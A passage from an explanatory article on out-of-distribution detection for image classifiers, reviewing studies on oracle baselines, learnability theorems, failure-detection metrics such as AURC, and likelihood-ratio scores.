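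Logit scores did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, which Li and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. This example is less convincing because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that these images often show zebras, a known class, so some of the confidence may have been justified.

Measuring the disagreement among several plausible models doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Li and colleagues argue that such models agree more and more as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar objects still exist. They tested this by fitting a range of plausible last layers for three classes, and detection got worse with more training data. But enough data will determine the weights of a single linear layer. The argument is weaker for whole networks, which could agree on every familiar image and still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

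### How much could a better score recover?

A score can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score uses that information badly. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet networks, a linear classifier that learns to separate in-distribution features from outlier features using labelled examples of both. They tested each oracle on new images from the same sources, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the outlier sets.

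They also tried to improve the Mahalanobis distance by giving it only the most useful features. They found the main directions in which the features of both groups varied, tried keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, and chose the number with the highest AUROC. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance then has three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = (1 - A_{\text{oracle}}) + (A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}}) + (A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}})$$

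The first part estimates the error from missing information, and the last part is the error from irrelevant features. Selecting features raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. On the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

The selection doesn't carry over to other outliers, though. On ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who has only in-distribution images can't tell which directions to keep.

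Using larger networks brings only gradual improvement. The largest of the 12 that Li and colleagues compared was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, and its linear oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't, so the figure is only an estimate. An AUROC near 95% would be an excellent result for a real detector. The best of six ordinary scores fell well short of it, so for this network the larger difficulty is knowing which features to use.

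Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 tests without leaked classes. A linear classifier trained with labels for both inliers and outliers had AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without outlier labels matched it. In one test, where the outliers were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88% and the detectors scored between 51% and 60%.

### What can a detector learn without seeing outliers?

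Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this question mathematically. They consider pairings $D$ of an in-distribution source and an outlier source. If a share $\alpha$ of the test images are outliers, the risk of a rule $h$, which either labels an image or flags it, is

$$R_D^{\alpha}(h) = \alpha \, R_D^{\text{out}}(h) + (1-\alpha) \, R_D^{\text{in}}(h)$$

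Here $R_D^{\text{in}}$ is the average loss on familiar images, from wrong labels and false alarms, and $R_D^{\text{out}}$ is the average loss from accepting outliers. A training procedure $A$ receives only a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled in-distribution images. Detection is learnable with a set of rules $\mathcal{H}$ if some procedure satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D^{\alpha}(h)\right] \leq \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

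for every pairing under consideration and every $\alpha$. In words, with enough training images the procedure must come as close as we like to the best available rule, whatever the outliers are and however common they are.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if every pairing is allowed and $|\phi \circ \mathcal{H}| > 1$, where $\phi$ reduces each rule's output to "accept" or "flag". The second condition means only that at least two rules disagree on whether to flag some image.

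The difficulty comes from overlap between the two groups. Suppose half of the outliers are indistinguishable from half of the familiar images, and a rule handles all the other images correctly. If it accepts the ambiguous images, its error rate is $\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of images that are outliers. If it flags them, the error rate is $(1-\alpha)/2$. With one outlier in every ten images, accepting gives 5% errors and flagging gives 45%. With nine outliers in every ten, the figures are reversed. We can't determine $\alpha$ from the training images, so no procedure can make the right choice in both cases.

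AUROC doesn't depend on $\alpha$, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar impossibility result for it. An example adapted from Li and colleagues shows why. Suppose each image is a single number, and familiar images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the outliers follow the same curve centred on 2, the best score is the number itself, with an AUROC of 92.1%. If they are centred on −2, the same score has an AUROC of 7.9%. The training data are identical in both cases, so they can't show which score to use.

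There are also positive results. If the possible in-distribution sources are finite in number and the space of images is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility condition" holds. For each in-distribution source and every $\epsilon > 0$, there must be one rule $h_\epsilon$ in $\mathcal{H}$ that satisfies both

$$R_D^{\text{in}}(h_\epsilon) \leq \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D^{\text{in}}(h) + \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_D^{\text{out}}(h_\epsilon) \leq \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D^{\text{out}}(h) + \epsilon$$

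for every outlier source that might accompany it. In other words, a single rule must be almost as good as possible at labelling familiar images and at flagging each possible kind of outlier. A cat-and-dog classifier that will only ever meet airplanes and house numbers can satisfy this by flagging everything except cats and dogs. It can't if some outliers are identical to pictures of known cats, because the rule would have to both accept and flag them.

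Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable, with suitable rules, if there is a minimum distance between familiar images and outliers, which is how they describe far outliers. They leave open when detection is learnable for near outliers, which may overlap with the known classes. Photographs of cats and dogs probably don't overlap in the strict sense, since people can tell them apart. But their features in the three-class network did overlap, and a gap between the photographs doesn't help a score that uses only those features.

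The theory may be too pessimistic. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learning, which roughly means that one amount of training data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, in which the amount can vary between cases. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learning. The impossibility theorems also rule out only a guarantee for all outliers, so a detector can still do well on a particular benchmark.

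### Testing for the classifier's failures instead

Jaeger and colleagues test whether a score ranks the classifier's wrong answers as less trustworthy than its right ones, whatever caused the errors, so they don't have to define "unfamiliar".

Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). We accept images one at a time, from most to least confident, note the error rate among the accepted images at each step, and average these rates. Suppose a classifier's answers to four images, in that order, are right, right, wrong and right. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 14.6%. If the wrong answer had ranked last, the AURC would be 6.3%. Lower is better. A more accurate classifier also tends to get a lower AURC, so a detector cannot improve its score by making the classifier produce extra mistakes that are easy to catch.

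The table gives AURC in percent for transformers trained on CIFAR-100. For the second row, the classifier learned groups of related classes, and Jaeger and colleagues held back one class from each group for the test.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 1.42 | 2.35 | 2.14 |
| Held-back classes from known groups | 7.00 | 8.61 | 15.8 |
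| Damaged images | 6.90 | 7.90 | 8.34 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| House numbers from SVHN | 45.6 | 45.2 | 47.0 |

MSP did best in the first three rows, and the other two scores beat it only on new classes. Across six datasets, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines over the whole range of failures. But the study covered only a few outlier detectors and didn't include ViM, ReAct or the nearest-neighbour distance.

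Like AUPR, AURC depends on the mix of test images. If half of them are outliers and the classifier makes no other errors, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 15.3%, because the average includes thresholds at which the classifier accepts outliers. The high values in the last two rows therefore don't mean that the scores ranked those images badly.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding error that can make MSP look worse than it is. At 32-bit precision, which is often used, many high softmax probabilities round to exactly 1, which creates ties. On a CIFAR-10 transformer, switching to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for finding misclassified images from 85.9% to 94.9%.

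### Outliers and ordinary mistakes can get the same scores

A detector meant to catch failures can give outliers and misclassified images of known classes the same score, since it should flag both, but one meant to find new kinds of object has to distinguish between them.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers. They trained three types of network on CIFAR and clothing photographs, using correct labels and labels with various errors. They compared the outliers with the known images that each classifier got right, and separately with those it got wrong.

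MSP's median AUROC for separating outliers from misclassified images was about 50%, so it typically did no better than guessing, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Only four detectors had a median of 60% or more: Gram, ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance. Gram and the Mahalanobis version that combines several layers did well on ResNets but often did worse than guessing on the other types of network.

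These results help explain why more accurate classifiers often seem better at detecting outliers. If a classifier labels a share $a$ of the known images correctly, the usual AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose the AUROC for separating outliers from correctly classified images, $A_{\text{correct}}$, is 92%, and the AUROC for separating them from misclassified images, $A_{\text{wrong}}$, is 50%. If the classifier's accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, the overall AUROC rises from 79.4% to 89.9%, even though the detector is no better at separating outliers from either group. Vaze and colleagues reported a strong correlation between accuracy and detection, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that it partly reflects this effect.

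Errors in the training labels also make detection worse. When crowd workers relabelled CIFAR-10 and a majority vote decided each label, 9% of the labels were wrong. Training on them lowered the median AUROC by more than 5%. Standard benchmarks use carefully labelled data, so their results may be too optimistic for a company that collects its labels cheaply. Even when the classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, all 20 detectors still separated outliers poorly from misclassified images in tests with unseen birds and aircraft.

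### Does it help to know the likely outliers?

A developer might reply that a detector doesn't have to recognise everything unfamiliar, only the outliers that the system is likely to meet. If those are known, the natural score compares how likely the image is under each source:

$$S(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{out}) - \log p(x \mid \text{in})$$

Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that this likelihood ratio is a principled method rather than a patch for the failures of ordinary likelihoods, such as the reversal on SVHN.

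In the example with single numbers, a developer who knows nothing about the outliers could use the distance from 0, which has an AUROC of 85.5% whether the outliers are centred on 2 or −2. A developer who expects them to be centred on 2 could instead use the likelihood ratio, which ranks images by the number itself. This raises AUROC by 6.6 points to 92.1% if the developer is right, but lowers it by 77.6 points to 7.9% if the outliers are centred on −2.

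Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third "outlier" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for new images of bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In Lee and Kang's 2026 results, detectors fitted on some outlier datasets similarly lost much of their advantage on others.

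The reply is therefore sound for a food app that mostly has to reject selfies, provided the developer tests it on selfies. It is much weaker for a self-driving car, Li and colleagues' example of a system whose outliers differ each time. They conclude that researchers should develop methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. But that probability also depends on the other distribution, so a better method would still need some assumption about the outliers.

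Even when outliers are unpredictable, a weak detector can be useful if people don't assume an accepted image is familiar. In Li and colleagues' tests of 14 networks on three outlier sets, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of outliers when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet images. A reviewer who checked every flagged image would see about a third of the outliers, and the classifier would give the rest a known label without warning.
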